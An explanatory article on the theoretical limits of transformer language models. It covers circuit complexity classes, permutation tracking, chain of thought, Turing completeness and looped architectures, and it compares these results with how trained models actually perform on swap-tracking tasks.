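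Mathematicians know of shortcuts that take a fixed number of rounds for four people, but none for five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be turned into a list of rearrangements of five objects, so a shortcut for five people would work for every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. Most complexity theorists believe no such shortcut exists. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can track the five people through lists of every length.

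Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that the same difficulty arises in more familiar tasks. Moves of five chess pieces can reproduce any list of rearrangements of the five people, so working out the final position from moves that give only the starting and finishing squares is at least as hard as tracking the people. Working out what some short Python programs do is also at least as hard.

The argument depends on two theorems and a conjecture. The theorems are that these transformers stay within TC<sup>0</sup> and that the five-person problem is as hard as anything in NC<sup>1</sup>. The conjecture, that NC<sup>1</sup> is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>, is unproved, as is the one behind the claim that learning human behaviour from data is intractable. Complexity theorists are a long way from settling whether NC<sup>1</sup> is larger. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive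 Power of Transformers*, it is still open whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals all of P.

The limit also concerns whether one transformer can handle lists of every length. For any particular length, some transformer with enough layers can do the task, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result doesn't rule out a model solving such problems when the input is small.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a limit that needs no conjecture. Their task is a chain of look-ups, a little like finding the manager of an employee's manager's manager. They proved that a transformer with L layers can't do a chain of this kind when

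$$H \cdot d \cdot p \;\le\; n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the lists of numbers, p the number of bits in each number and n the length of the input. The theorem is an advance in mathematics, but it has no direct bearing on real models. Even if the product on the left were only 1,000, far less than in any useful model, a two-layer transformer would reach this limit only on inputs of at least 10<sup>768</sup> tokens.

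### Writing the steps down

The limits change when the model can write a chain of thought, which acts as a loop. Each result it writes goes back in at the first layer, and Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

For the five people, the model can write out the rows of the table above. To produce each new row, it needs only the previous row and the next swap. It changes two names and copies the other three, so each swap takes the same small amount of work. For a thousand swaps, it writes about 5,000 names. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to the input is enough for every problem of this type.

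A model gains little or nothing from writing a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Suppose a model could write only ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. There are 1,024 such texts, so a large enough circuit could try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. With logarithmic growth, the number of possible texts increases slowly enough for this method to work for inputs of any length.

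Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the length of the chain of thought can grow as any fixed power of the input's length. Transformers can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can work out each token in polynomial time, and so can also work out polynomially many tokens in polynomial time. They can solve every problem in P because each token they write can stand for one step of a computer program.

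Li and colleagues reached a similar result through circuits. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention looks up the gate's two inputs, which are either in the question or among the tokens already written, and the second part of the layer combines them. A circuit with a million gates takes about a million tokens. Their setup is less strict than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which uses the same weights for every input length. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each length and store the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each token's position.

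Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one they mostly got about 20 per cent right, which is what guessing among five possibilities would give. A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained control models that had to predict the intermediate results but couldn't read them back. These models still did badly, which suggests that reading the results back made the difference. Other researchers had already found that writing a row of dots before the answer works no better than answering at once, which fits this explanation because dots don't record any results.

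P includes a wide range of problems, but a chain of thought of polynomial length can still be too long to be practical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain that grows as the cube of the input length would have a billion tokens.

### An endless tape

Some proofs go further and show that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that the architecture can imitate every Turing machine. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, moving one square at a time. Given enough time, Turing machines can carry out any computation that a computer can.

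A transformer has nowhere to keep an endless tape, so in these proofs the text it writes serves as the tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote at one step and which way the head moved. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how the model determines which symbol is on the current square. Suppose the head started on square 0, wrote A and moved right, wrote B and moved right, then wrote C and moved left. The model adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1, to find that the head is now on square 1. Attention then finds the last earlier step at which the head was on square 1, which was the second, and retrieves the B written there.

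Each proof idealises the transformer. The first, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), needed numbers of unlimited precision, which can store any amount of information. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) needed only logarithmic precision, but they assumed a form of attention that divides all its weight equally among the best-matching positions. Real attention gives every position at least a little weight. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved the result for the kind of attention that language models use, as long as the model also receives information about how far apart tokens are.

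The remaining idealisation is that the text can go on for ever, whereas a real model can read only a limited number of tokens. This limit is not specific to transformers, since a laptop has finite memory too. Turing completeness also does not imply intelligence. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is Turing complete but is not considered intelligent. The proofs refute the claim that a transformer can't carry out certain computations however long it is allowed to write, but they don't show that any trained model carries them out.

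### More layers, or the same layers again

Developers can also give a model more serial steps by adding layers. Ten rounds of combining were enough for a thousand room swaps, so a modest number of layers should be enough for a long list. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can track the five people through any list without writing anything down if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network.

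They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 symbols in problems like the room swaps, and 80 layers for 440,000. These figures need some caution because they imply about four layers for each doubling of the input, while the repeating block of layers in the main theorem has eight. At eight layers per doubling, 80 layers would be enough for only a few hundred symbols.

Widening the layers is far less effective than adding more. If the usual conjectures hold, a model with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length to solve the same problems.

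The transformer in this proof is looped, meaning it runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This gives it some of the recurrence that brains have and ordinary transformers lack. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped model can do whatever a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations, provided the chain involves no random choices. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) describes related constructions, some of which run classical algorithms for finding the shortest route through a network. A looped model keeps its intermediate results as lists of numbers, which hold more information than a single word but which people can't read directly.

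A transformer that answers at once is limited by how many steps it can take in a row and how precisely it can store their results, not by its simplicity. A looped transformer has a shorter description than an ordinary one with the same number of steps, because its layers share their weights, yet it can handle longer inputs. A recurrent network is simpler still, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that one with a single layer learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. However, recurrent networks are slow to train on large amounts of text because they have to read one item after another.

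### The same limits applied to a brain

A brain that has to answer quickly also has time for few steps in a row. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, while a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. The brain must therefore recognise it in roughly 100 consecutive steps, with many neurons working in parallel. A large transformer has about as many layers, although a neuron's response and a layer are very different kinds of step.

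A brain can send signals round its loops again if it has more time, but it has a finite number of noisy neurons and a finite life, so no unaided brain is Turing complete. Few people could even multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads. A person with unlimited paper and patience could imitate any Turing machine, but that is the same kind of idealisation as a transformer with an endless text.

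As with the quadratic equation, the result depends on which aids the person and the model may use. A person who has to answer immediately after glancing at a list of 1,000 swaps will fail, and a model without a chain of thought probably will too. Someone who concludes from the TC<sup>0</sup> result that transformers can't reason as people do is usually comparing a model without a chain of thought to a person who has an hour to work on the problem.

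### What trained models do with the task

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave ten language models lists of room swaps among five people. The models could reason in writing, but Lee told them not to run code or use other tools. An answer counted only if all five rooms were right. These are the results for lists of 1,000 swaps, with five lists per model:

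| Lists solved, out of five | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 4 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 |
| 1 | Grok 4.7 |
| 0 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra |

On average, three of the four models in the bottom row placed fewer people correctly than they would have by answering that nobody had moved. Nemotron-3-Ultra used all 32,768 of its allowed tokens each time without giving a final answer. Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. This is close to 30 tokens per swap at every length, which is consistent with the theory, in which the chain grows in proportion to the input.

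Lee also gave several models the easier job of listing who swapped with whom, and had an ordinary program combine the swaps. All seven models tested this way at every length got everything right, including the four in the bottom row. So those four could read the swaps but failed to combine them. Five lists are too few to rank the models precisely, but the gap between five out of five and none is too wide to put down to chance. Lee works for a company called Attractor Dynamics and was also testing this way of dividing the work between a model and a program.

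A smaller test in the same study shows how little the theorems explain about such failures. Qwen3.8-27B had to combine two rearrangements of five items. Without writing any steps, it got 3 out of 100 right, and its usual mistake was to copy the latest rearrangement instead of combining the two. When it could write steps, it got 96 right. The TC<sup>0</sup> result can't explain the first score, because it limits only what a model can do as inputs grow, and combining two rearrangements needs only one round of the parallel method. Some setting of the weights could very probably have done the task without written steps, but training hadn't found one.

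When it wrote out its steps, the same model was right every time at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. At 128 it got every step right in six of eight attempts, and at 256 in one of four. No theoretical limit rules out success at these lengths either. But a model that is right 99.5 per cent of the time at each step will complete 256 steps without an error only about 28 per cent of the time, and the proofs do not guarantee that a trained model will be more reliable than that.

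Training can also produce solutions that don't work on longer lists. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to combine rearrangements of five objects learn a largely separate solution for each list length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) suggests that a similar task is hard to learn partly because the few tokens that decide the answer are scattered among many routine ones, and standard training can produce a model that gets only the routine ones right.

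Training matched theory more closely in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 experiments, where the depth a transformer needed to learn such tasks grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, much as their proof predicted. A model's design also affects how well a learned method extends to longer sequences. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) compared three models trained on sequences of 4 to 18 rearrangements and tested on sequences of up to 180. Mamba did slightly better than a standard GPT-2 transformer, but a third model, whose design builds in something like the pairwise combining of swaps, made very few errors even on the much longer sequences.
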